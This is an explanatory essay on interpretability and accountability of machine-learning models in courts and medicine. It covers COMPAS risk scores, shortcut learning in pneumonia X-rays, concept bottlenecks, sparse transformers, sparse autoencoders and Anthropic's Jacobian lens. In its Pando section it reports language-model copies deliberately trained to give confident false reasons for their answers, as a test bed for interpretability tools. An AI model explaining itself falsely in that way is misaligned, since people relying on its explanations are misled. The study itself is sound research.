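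For example, suppose a court has a secret scoring system that gives 2 points for each conviction and 3 points for being under 25. Before the first hearing, the court seals each point value w by picking a random number r, calculating 2^w × 3^r, and publishing only the remainder after division by 23.

| Item | Secret points (w) | Secret random number (r) | 2^w × 3^r | Published remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
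| Each conviction | 2 | 2 | 36 | 13 |
| Under 25 | 3 | 5 | 1,944 | 12 |

A 22-year-old with three convictions scores 3 × 2 + 3 = 9. The court tells him this score and the matching total of the random numbers, 3 × 2 + 5 = 11. He can now make two calculations:

- From the published numbers, 13³ × 12 = 26,364, which leaves a remainder of 6.
- From what the court told him, 2⁹ × 3¹¹ = 90,699,264, which also leaves 6.

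They match because multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents, so combining the sealed numbers adds up the hidden points. If the court had given him an extra point and claimed a score of 10, the second remainder would have been 12. With numbers this small, the court could search for a different random total that hides the extra point. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes the search impractical.

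With this simple version, a few defendants could work out the points by comparing their scores. Kroll and colleagues suggest a more elaborate technique, a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the court prove that the sealed rule puts the defendant in the high-risk group without revealing his exact score or anything else about the rule.

The proof shows that the court fixed its rule in advance and applied it to this defendant, but not that the rule is fair or even sensible. A rule that added five points for being Black would pass if the court applied it consistently. The court could also prove that the rule does not use race. But Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, points out that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so technical constraints can't guarantee that a system is free of bias. For example, a rule that counts convictions will reflect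 how heavily the police patrol a defendant's neighbourhood. To find out whether the rule is fair, someone has to read it or study its results for many defendants. If a higher court orders the lower court to reveal the rule, the commitment at least guarantees that the revealed rule is the one the lower court used.

### Shortcuts and data that change

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about, rather than the model's complexity. One of her examples is a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding even though nobody can follow its calculations.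 She contrasts it with a network said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces, where the evidence for any such link is weak and simplifying the network would not strengthen it.

Her argument concerns understanding the world, so it doesn't help a defendant who wants to know which facts raised his score. Even for scientists, part of the evidence for a link has to be about what the model responds to. Doctors would learn nothing about skin cancer from a network that responded to something other than the mole.

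In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. On new images from those two institutions, it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93.1% of the time. On images from Indiana University's hospitals, the figure fell to 81.5%.

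The network could use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could tell which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have been right about 86% of the time. Rudin adds that the network picked up the word "portable" printed on some images, which identifies the type of scanner. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds. She believes an interpretable model would have exposed the problem.

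Defenders of testing can reply that a test exposed the problem. London's requirement to try a model on several datasets would have revealed the drop in Indiana before any patient was at risk. Zech and colleagues also investigated the cause by experiment, without needing an account of the network's individual weights. When they equalised the pneumonia rates at the two training sites, the network did about as well in Indiana as on images from those sites. When they made the rate at one site ten times higher, its score on images from the training sites rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

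The reply depends on someone choosing the right test. If every hospital in the trial used portable scanners for its sickest patients, the scanner shortcut would work in all of them and fail later, when a hospital started using portable scanners for everybody. Inspecting the model might reveal the shortcut earlier, but only if the inspector recognised it as one.

A model that uses no shortcut can also become misleading when the patients change. Suppose a network detects 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients who don't have it. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34%, about 82% of the patients it flags have pneumonia, but at Indiana's rate of about 1%, only 8% do. The network's error rates are the same in both places, but a doctor in Indiana who trusted its alarms as much as a doctor at Mount Sinai would treat many people who don't have pneumonia. Durán and Jongsma accept that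 reliability varies between institutions. They say that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

Defenders of this view say to keep testing the model when conditions change. This is practical for X-rays, where doctors may learn within days whether a patient had pneumonia. Testing is much slower in criminal justice, where a court that predicts rearrest within two years has to wait at least two years to check a prediction. By then the police may have changed whom they arrest. The court also never learns whether the people it detained would have been rearrested if it had released them. Somebody also has to do the checking, and nobody did for one Dutch risk tool.

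## Whether neural networks can be made analysable

If inspectors could understand how a neural network works internally, they would not have to guess which shortcuts to test for. Several factors make networks hard to understand, and designers can change only some of those factors.

### Why networks resist analysis

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The small network from the two-input example has 10,501 parameters, and a language model, a network that produces text, may have billions. Reading eight billion parameters at one per second would take about 250 years. Designers can build smaller networks, but these usually perform worse.

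Reading every parameter would not help much anyway, because none has a set meaning. Training rewards correct outputs, and nothing in it makes one unit stand for one idea. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, discuss a suspected cause called superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several. Suppose a network uses two internal numbers for three facts about a defendant (invented values):

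| Fact | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 1 | 0 |
| Many convictions | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| No job | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the first number is −0.5, the defendant may have many convictions or no job, and a reader needs the second number to know which. The values for several facts add up, so a defendant with all three gets 0 and 0, the same as a defendant with none. A network can still work well despite this overlap if the facts rarely occur together, but a person who looks at one number at a time will misread it. Designers can make a network more likely to represent one concept per unit, and most of the designs below are meant to do this.

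The internal numbers are also continuous. Twenty on-off switches have about a million settings, which a computer can list, but twenty continuous values have infinitely many. Designers can force many of the values to zero, though the size of the others may still matter.

Networks are nonlinear too, so the effect of one weight depends on many others. Designers can't remove the nonlinearity, because layers that only multiply and add are equivalent to a single linear formula. But they can confine it to one part of the network and keep the last step linear.

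Finally, training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, with no record of the reasons for them. Two runs that start from different random weights can produce different networks that predict equally well. Designers still need training because nobody can set billions of weights by hand, but they can change what it rewards or override some of its results.

### Comparing an image with stored cases

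*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network from Rudin's group that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. An ordinary image network first converts each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers. The program stores prototypes, which are the lists for particular patches of training photographs, such as one bird's wing. For each prototype, it finds the most similar patch in the new photograph and calculates a similarity score. Each species' total is a weighted sum of these scores.

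In an invented example, a photograph scores 3.0 for similarity to a stored image of a cardinal's wing and 2.0 for similarity to a stored image of a cardinal's head, with weights of 1.2 and 0.8. The total for "cardinal" is 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2, and a user can compare each stored image with the patch of the photograph that it matched. Chen and colleagues reported that the design was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same type.

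The user sees that two patches match but not which features made them match. These could be colour, texture or something people would not notice, because the program compares lists of numbers that an ordinary, opaque network produced. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that even faint traces of JPEG compression could distort the comparisons. A doctor shown two similar-looking X-rays might therefore assume that the network had matched the shadow on the lung when it had matched the image quality.

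### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes a network's prediction pass through a layer of named concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and tried it on knee X-rays, among other things. One part of the network estimates features that a radiologist would record, such as bone spurs, and a second part predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. Training therefore needs every image to be labelled with both the concepts and the final answer, and it penalises errors in predicting either.

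Koh and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on the X-rays. On bird photographs, their bottleneck network misidentified about 20% of the birds when they trained its two parts together, compared with about 18% for a standard network. Training the parts separately raised the error to about 24%.

Training the parts together brings a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a bail tool reads case files and estimates whether a defendant has a steady job, and each full point on this concept lowers the risk score by 2. Two defendants both have steady jobs, but the tool gives the older one 0.9 and the younger one 0.7, because giving young people lower values improved the final prediction during training. The younger defendant's risk score is therefore 0.4 higher. The printout correctly shows how much the number contributed, but labels the difference as employment when the real cause is age. *Scaling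 Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

Separate training reduces leakage because the second part is trained on the true concepts rather than the altered estimates. The bird results suggest that this can lower accuracy. If the list of concepts is too short for the task, the network either predicts worse or encodes the missing information in its estimates of the listed concepts. Some later designs add a channel for unnamed information, which reduces this problem but leaves part of the prediction unexplained.

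### Transformers with most weights at zero

A transformer is the kind of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Its layers update these lists repeatedly, and steps called attention copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many units.

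They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest group of units, called a circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance, which is good evidence that the model depends on it.

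The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the text.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (an invented figure). A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so after ten tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. After 20 tokens the average has fallen to 0.1, and the model writes only one. Gao and colleagues worked out from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, which tests on short lists alone would have missed. The complete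 model did make the mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to ever match the most capable models. On harder tasks, the circuits still contain units that do several jobs. The researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day's work.

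*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have also begun to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's value for "type of quotation mark" and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task.

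### A language model built around named concepts

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, applies the concept bottleneck to a language model with eight billion parameters. To build a list of concepts broad enough for general text, the company had another language model tag 44 million passages, grouped about 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and merged the groups into some 33,000 named concepts. A smaller program then labelled every passage in the training collection.

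Nine people judged a sample of the concepts from only the words most typical of each. In 55% of their responses they said the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they called them incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the machine-written names at an average of 3.98 out of 5, and that of names written by other people at 3.50. The names therefore describe the word lists reasonably well, but these ratings do not establish that the model uses each concept as its name suggests.

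Most language models learn by predicting the next token. Steerling-8B learns by filling in tokens that the training program has hidden, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. A large transformer produces a list of numbers for each position, and the concept layer rewrites this list as a sum:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own direction, which the layer multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The model has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and it develops them during training without labels. The last step, which turns h into a score for each possible token, is linear, so the score splits exactly into the same parts. Here is an invented breakdown for the word "bail":

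| Source | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| "Criminal procedure" (activation 0.9 × effect 3.0) | 2.7 |
| "Sport" (activation 0.1 × effect −1.0) | −0.1 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.9 |
| Remainder | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.0 |

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the scores in Steerling-8B. Their measure adds the sizes of the named and unnamed totals, then divides by the combined size of the named, unnamed and remainder parts. In the example, this gives (2.6 + 1.9) / 5.0, or 90%, although the named concepts supply only 52%. The 87.6% therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's output a person could put into words. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder altogether, but this weakened the model's abilities too much.

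A user can trace a piece of output to the concepts that contributed to it and to the words of the prompt that mattered. The list of concepts is exact as arithmetic. To find the words that mattered, the program uses Integrated Gradients, starting from the special token that marks a hidden word. This token appeared constantly in the model's training, so it is a more sensible stand-in for "no information" than an arbitrary blank. But the method also runs the model on blends of this token and the real word, which are not normal training inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues found Integrated Gradients close to guessing on some questions about how a change to the input would affect the output.

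The third trace retrieves similar passages from the training data. A separate program turned about 11 billion passages into lists of numbers, and a search finds those closest to the new output. When Madsen and colleagues searched for passages taken from the index itself, the right one was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but not that a retrieved passage influenced the output, and they say they are measuring similarity rather than causation.

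On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of other open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ from it in data and design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the concept layer itself lowers performance. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models, with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They describe the drop as small and constant across scales. This is plausible because the layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

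It is unclear from the small models, however, whether a model of Steerling's type would approach a lower prediction error with or without the concept layer, given unlimited size and data. The 90% interval for that error runs from about 0.14 to 2.47 with the layer and from 1.95 to 2.84 without it. The trend did predict Steerling-8B's own error fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72.

After its main training, Madsen and colleagues' model scored 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, and 14% on a set of school mathematics problems. They attribute the low scores to a schedule that hid too many tokens late in training and to a shortage of mathematics and code. A short trial of further training with a better schedule and data mixture raised the scores to 41.6% and 32.8%. They then gave the model a longer run of the same kind.

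The main-trained model also responded badly to steering, in which a user strengthens a concept to change what the model writes. In a test with 72 concepts, another language model rated the results from 0 to 2. Steering brought out the concept slightly more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was rated much worse (0.97 against 1.59). The later training included practice with steering.

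Guide Labs produced all these results itself, and a language model did much of the judging. An independent test could check whether people predict Steerling-8B's behaviour better with the concept list than without it, and whether the named concepts leak, meaning that they carry more information than their names suggest. The training does not prevent such leakage, and it penalises only linear overlap between named and unnamed concepts.

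Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the last step. It can show a user that "criminal procedure" raised the score for "bail", but the eight-billion-parameter transformer that set the activation of "criminal procedure" is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

### Reading ordinary networks after training

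Other researchers look for concepts in a network after it has been trained, without changing it. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a very large dictionary of features and reconstructs each list of the network's internal numbers as a sum of a few entries. Researchers then name an entry by looking at the texts that activate it. In the three-fact example, a good dictionary would have one entry each for youth, convictions and unemployment, even though the network stores all three in only two numbers.

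Such dictionaries have produced striking entries, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Madsen and colleagues object that an entry can help to reconstruct the numbers even if the network doesn't use it to make its prediction. They cite Korznikov and colleagues, who found that autoencoders with different random starting points learned different features, and that random dictionaries did as well as trained ones on some tests. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this criticism, but a court would have the same worry if two experts analysed the same network and produced different dictionaries.

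*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, uses a different method, the Jacobian lens. It translates the internal numbers at a middle layer into the words they tend to make the model produce, either immediately or later. To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in that layer's numbers would change the numbers at the final layer, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

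J = average of ∂(final numbers) / ∂(middle numbers)

Multiplying a new list of middle numbers by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and changed its internal numbers before it answered. Swapping the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made the model answer "rugby". Over many such trials, the new item was among the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

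The researchers also built a fuller representation of each concept from the model's internal numbers and split it into the part the lens can express and the rest. Swapping the lens part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the rest in 5%, although the lens part made up only 6% to 7% of the concept's variation. This is strong evidence that the lens captures what the model can report. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights.

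The lens works only for concepts with a single-token name, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A model can also use a fact that never appears in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue a passage in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked about when the events took place. Similarly, a lending model could depend on an applicant's race without "race" appearing in a readout.

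Nobody has an answer key for checking such readings of an ordinary network. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) made one by training 720 copies of a small language model to follow known rules. Each copy received ten facts about a case, such as a car someone might buy, and answered yes or no according to a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the facts. Some copies learned to give the true reason for their answers, some to give a confident false reason, and some to give none.

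Another language model, acting as investigator, saw ten cases with their answers, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A separate model then applied this rule to the copy's other 90 cases. When the copies explained themselves truthfully, reading their explanations worked at least as well as any tool for examining the model's internals. When the explanations were false or absent, tools that measure how steeply the answer changes with each fact raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and a method for tracing circuits gave no reliable benefit.

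Many tools failed because they mostly detected the facts in the input and their values, rather than whether those facts affected the answer. A tool that detected a defendant's age inside the network would help him little, since his age is already in the file.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here *I* is the amount of information the tool's output gives about the decision beyond what the investigator can already get from the examples, any explanation and the new case. If the investigator could have learned the rule by asking, looking inside the network adds no information and *I* is zero. Studies that don't compare a tool with simple questioning can therefore overstate how much the tool adds.

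Real networks are usually larger than these copies and contain no tidy decision tree, so Zhong and colleagues think the tools would work even less well outside the laboratory. But the test may have been unfair to sparse autoencoders, because it used existing dictionaries for the underlying model, which may have had no entries for the newly planted rules. A skilled person might also use the tools more effectively than a language model did.

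### What a defendant or a court could use

Concept bottlenecks give an affected person the most to challenge. If a tool processes a case file and lists "no fixed address" as a reason for a high score, the defendant can produce a tenancy agreement, and the court can correct that value and run the last step again. Leakage weakens this remedy, because the value for that concept may also have encoded other information, and the values for other concepts may still reflect the mistake. The design is most useful for images and free text. A tool like COMPAS starts from named answers to a questionnaire, so a court would gain more from a short rule list or scoring system.

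When a prototype network compares a patient's case with a stored one, the patient can show both to another doctor, who can judge whether they are alike. But neither the patient nor the doctor can tell from the pictures alone which kind of resemblance affected the network's prediction.

So far, only specialists can understand the sparse transformer's circuits. But a specialist who finds a fault in one can demonstrate it in a way anybody can follow, for example by showing that a longer list makes the model write the wrong bracket. A judge could see the mistake without understanding the circuit. Such demonstrations are unlikely soon for a model that reads case files, given how much work it took to explain how a model chooses brackets.

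Someone harmed by a false statement from Steerling-8B could read the concept list without technical expertise and might find a passage in the training data that makes the same claim. That passage would be a good reason to question the developer, but it would not prove where the statement came from. The concept list also would not explain why the model treated the claim as relevant.

The Jacobian lens also produces ordinary words, which could give an investigator leads. A court should not accept the absence of a word as proof that a model ignored something. A court that can order access to the model can get a more direct answer by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the decision changes. For a model like those in *Pando*, with ten facts and 100 cases, changing every fact once in every case would take 1,000 runs, and the defendant's expert could repeat them.

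## Whether an interpretable model costs accuracy

Courts and hospitals would have less need to examine a neural network's internals if a model that people can understand predicted just as well. Rudin and defenders of black-box models disagree about how often interpretable models are as accurate.

### What each side claims

Rudin argues that a model need not sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. She writes that on well-prepared tabular data with meaningful columns, neural networks and random forests often have no significant advantage over logistic regression or rule lists. She reports that none of the problems she has worked on in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance required a complete black box.

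Her critics claim that the accuracy gap is common enough to matter. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, write that readable models may predict less well in complex settings. London also assumes a gap in arguing about patients whom a readable model would miss. She and her critics could both be right, since a gap absent from most datasets may still appear in the one a hospital needs. Researchers therefore have to measure how large the gap is on each kind of data.

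Rudin thinks much of the usual evidence that interpretable models are less accurate is poor. A 2016 chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but its axes have no units and it isn't based on any data. She also objects to comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018, because the newer method may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to interpretability. A fair test would compare the best available methods of each kind.

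Preparing the data can also hide part of the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. The linear models that Lipton and his coauthors fitted to clinical records were simple in form, but their inputs were too heavily processed for a doctor to follow.

### Predicting rearrest in Broward County

On the Broward County records, the three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin adds that the two wrongly flag a similar share of the people who do not reoffend and miss a similar share of those who do.

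The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about complexity than it may seem, because COMPAS is secret but apparently not complex. It does give courts a good reason not to pay for a secret formula. Researchers have to fit complex models to the same records to learn whether complexity improves accuracy.

Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS with a logistic regression that used seven facts about each defendant: age, sex, the charge, its degree, and three tallies of earlier offences. The regression was right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Their two-input model did about as well. Dressel had expected more data or a more complex classifier to improve accuracy, but she said it kept stopping at about 65%, as Route Fifty's *Study* (2018) reports.

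Equivant, formerly Northpointe, replied that COMPAS uses six factors to determine risk, according to The Dartmouth's *Crime predicting algorithm versus human research* (2018). If so, it is less surprising that a model with two inputs can match its accuracy than it would be if COMPAS used 137.

Dressel and Farid also compared COMPAS with untrained people. They recruited 400 participants online, showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. Individual answers were right about 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to 67% when several people voted on each defendant, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues drew a different conclusion from these results in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. The paper's full title describes the algorithm as more accurate than humans and as good as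 a group of 20 lay people.

### When people fall behind

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few facts, nearly all of them useful, and were told after each answer whether it was right. Judges, by contrast, read long files with much irrelevant detail and may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced.

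Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 predictions from 645 participants, using four sets of records. They told only some participants whether each answer was right. For two of the sets, some participants also saw ten additional risk factors, covering matters such as employment and drug use. The results for the two sets based on Broward County were:

| Predictor | Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | Violent rearrest (11% of defendants) |
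|---|---|---|
| People told whether each answer was right | 64% | 83% |
| People not told | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is rearrested | 52% | 89% |

The first column largely reproduces the earlier result. With 1,000 defendants, chance could move each model's figure by about three percentage points either way, so the regression's lead over COMPAS is not firm evidence that the regression is better. In the second column, people did much worse because they overestimated how many defendants would be violent, even though Lin and colleagues had told them the true rate. But COMPAS and the regression were only as accurate as the useless rule of predicting that nobody is rearrested, so accuracy is a poor measure when the outcome is rare.

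Lin and colleagues therefore also checked how well each method ranked people by risk. One set of records covered 1,954 people on probation, 176 of whom (about 9%) returned to custody. If an agency could supervise only half of the 1,954, the half that participants ranked riskiest when they had the additional risk factors would include 58% of those who returned. The figure was 74% for an established risk tool called the LSI-R and 80% for a logistic regression.

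This is good evidence for using an algorithm in place of unaided judgment, though the participants were not judges. The most successful algorithm was a logistic regression, which people can follow if its inputs are meaningful, so the result does not support using a black box. Lin and colleagues did not compare the regression with more complex models.

They did find that the regression ranked people better with the additional factors. Two inputs may be enough for the Broward County records, which contain little else of use, but a court with fuller records could lose accuracy by using only two. It could use a dozen and still keep the formula simple.

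Rudin cites two studies that directly compare simple and complex models: a 2017 study she wrote with Zeng and Ustun, and a 2013 study by Tollenaar and van der Heijden. She takes them to show that standard and interpretable methods predict reoffending about equally well, for many types of crime and definitions of reoffending.

### Better data instead of a more complex model

Rudin's project on New York's electrical grid suggests that the choice of algorithm can matter less than the quality of the data. On a fixed set of records, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Performance improved significantly when the team corrected the data after interpreting its models. She concludes that interpretability can raise accuracy over a whole project, even if a black box is slightly more accurate on the first version of the data.

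The argument is convincing for messy records that a team can keep improving, but weaker for a clean dataset. Readable models are not the only way to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to discover that their text classifier relied on the word "Posting". Rudin also accepts that a team may fit a black box to learn what level of performance is possible. The team could still use a readable model in the end if its performance came close enough.

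In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would fail to repay, and then to explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the data. As with the grid project, this is her own account of a problem she worked on, and specialists in interpretable models may get better accuracy from them than an ordinary bank could.

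### Why noise helps simple models

Rudin expects large Rashomon sets to contain simple models, and random noise in the outcomes is one reason to expect these sets to be large. According to Babbar and colleagues, Semenova and colleagues (2022 and 2023) and Boner and colleagues (2024) proved that simpler models with competitive performance exist for noisy tabular data.

A short calculation illustrates the idea, although it is much simpler than a general proof. Suppose a model would be wrong about a share e of people if chance played no part, and chance then reverses each person's outcome with probability q. The model is now wrong about the people it had misjudged and whose outcomes stayed the same, and about those it had judged correctly and whose outcomes changed:

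error = e × (1 − q) + (1 − e) × q = q + (1 − 2q) × e

In an invented example, a complex model has e = 5% and a simple one has e = 8%. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, their errors become 32.0% and 33.2%, so the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.2. With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the noise raises the error limit for the Rashomon set from 5.25% to 33.6%, so the set now includes the simple model.

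Noise also makes a complex model harder to fit. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in the records and then do worse on new cases. With enough data this problem shrinks, but the smaller gap in the formula remains.

The calculation assumes that chance is equally likely to reverse anyone's outcome, in either direction, whatever the person's age or record. It also assumes that the simple model is fairly accurate without noise. If its e were 30%, its error with noise would be 42%, far outside the limit.

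The effect of noise also depends on its source. Reoffending depends partly on events that nobody can foresee, such as losing a job, and this reduces the complex model's actual advantage in predicting what happens. But if clerks record the wrong diagnosis, the errors only make that advantage look smaller, and the simple model still misjudges three more patients in every hundred.

### Current evidence from tables

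The comparison by Selbæk and Hammer indicates how large the gap is on ordinary tabular data. They fitted random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines (another flexible method), and tuned each one separately. They measured performance by the AUC ("area under the curve"). If each person who has the outcome is paired with each person who does not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the person with the outcome higher.

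| Model | AUC | Correctly ordered pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four complex models | 0.917 | 917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 | 900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 883 |

Replacing the additive model with a typical complex one therefore puts about 17 more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order. The number of additional correct decisions can differ, because it also depends on where the user sets the threshold. Suppose the scores of ill and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, and a hospital accepts false alarms for 10% of healthy patients. A model with an AUC of 0.917 would then detect about 75% of the ill patients, compared with about 70% for a model with an AUC of 0.900. Detecting five more in every hundred ill patients would matter to a hospital, even though the two AUCs are close.

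A particular hospital or court can't use these averages to predict how much accuracy it would lose. They come from eight small datasets, of 270 to 5,404 rows each, on subjects as different as heart disease, spam and wine. Selbæk and Hammer chose tables with mostly continuous measurements and excluded a set of credit records because most of its columns were yes-or-no. The best of the four complex models on each dataset may also do better than their average.

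The additive model could be better as well, because it had no terms for pairs of inputs like those in the pneumonia model.

Selbæk and Hammer also did not test pretrained tabular models, networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one with little or no further fitting. If these models are better at finding combinations of inputs in small datasets, the gap could be wider than 17 pairs in 1,000. Rudin's weaker legal rule would help here, because it would require a vendor of such a model to report how a readable model performed on the same table.

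### Images and text

The accuracy gap is much larger for data without meaningful columns. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. A pixel has no fixed meaning. If the camera moves slightly to the left, a pixel that showed a bird's beak may show the sky.

Text has a similar problem, since the word "guilty" has a different effect after "not". An additive model of single pixels or words misses any effect of their combinations. In many tabular datasets those combinations add little, but in a photograph they carry most of the information. Photographs also often have less noisy labels, because people usually agree on whether one shows a bird, so a weaker model's disadvantage is easier to see.

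Designers can keep most of a network's accuracy if they make only part of it readable. On bird photographs, the prototype network and the jointly trained concept bottleneck lost at most a few percentage points of accuracy. Both still rely on an opaque network, so these results are not evidence that a model people could follow in full would also lose little accuracy.

For text, sparse transformers are easier for specialists to follow at every stage, but they need far more computation than ordinary models. No short rule list can summarise a case file, so a court that wants software to summarise one has to accept some opacity. The court can still limit the neural network to extracting facts, let the defendant check them, and calculate the risk with a simple formula.

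### Sending only some cases to a black box

A hybrid model is a compromise for tables on which a simple model does cost accuracy. It applies a few rules to the people they fit and sends everyone else to a black box. Jabbar Zare and colleagues reproduce this example, which an earlier study fitted to the COMPAS data:

1. If the person has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
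3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

The 45-year-old from the earlier example, who has three convictions, gets a decision from the third rule and can see exactly why. The 25-year-old with the same record gets a decision from the random forest, as does everyone under 24, whatever their record, because none of the rules applies to them.

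Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this kind of inequality by calculating the share of each group that the rules cover and subtracting the smallest share from the largest. If the rules covered 60% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants, the disparity would be 20 percentage points.

They tested four methods of building hybrid models on the COMPAS data and on two much larger sets of American records about income and employment. They ran each method at ten settings. At each setting, they fitted the model once to the original training data and 1,000 times to random resamples of it. They kept the models that were nearly as accurate as the original, as a sample of all such models, because listing every one would be impractical.

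The disparities by age, sex or race were substantial in nearly every experiment. In several cases they approached 100 percentage points, so the rules covered almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. On the COMPAS data, one method generally gave Black defendants a readable decision less often than other defendants. Disparities were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of people, and smaller when nearly everyone went to the same part of the model.

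Individuals could also get a readable decision by luck. If a share f of the near-equal models cover a person with their rules, Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure the arbitrariness as

1 − 2 × |f − 1/2|

A person scores 0 if all or none of the models cover them, and 1 if half do. High scores were more common when both parts of the model handled many cases.

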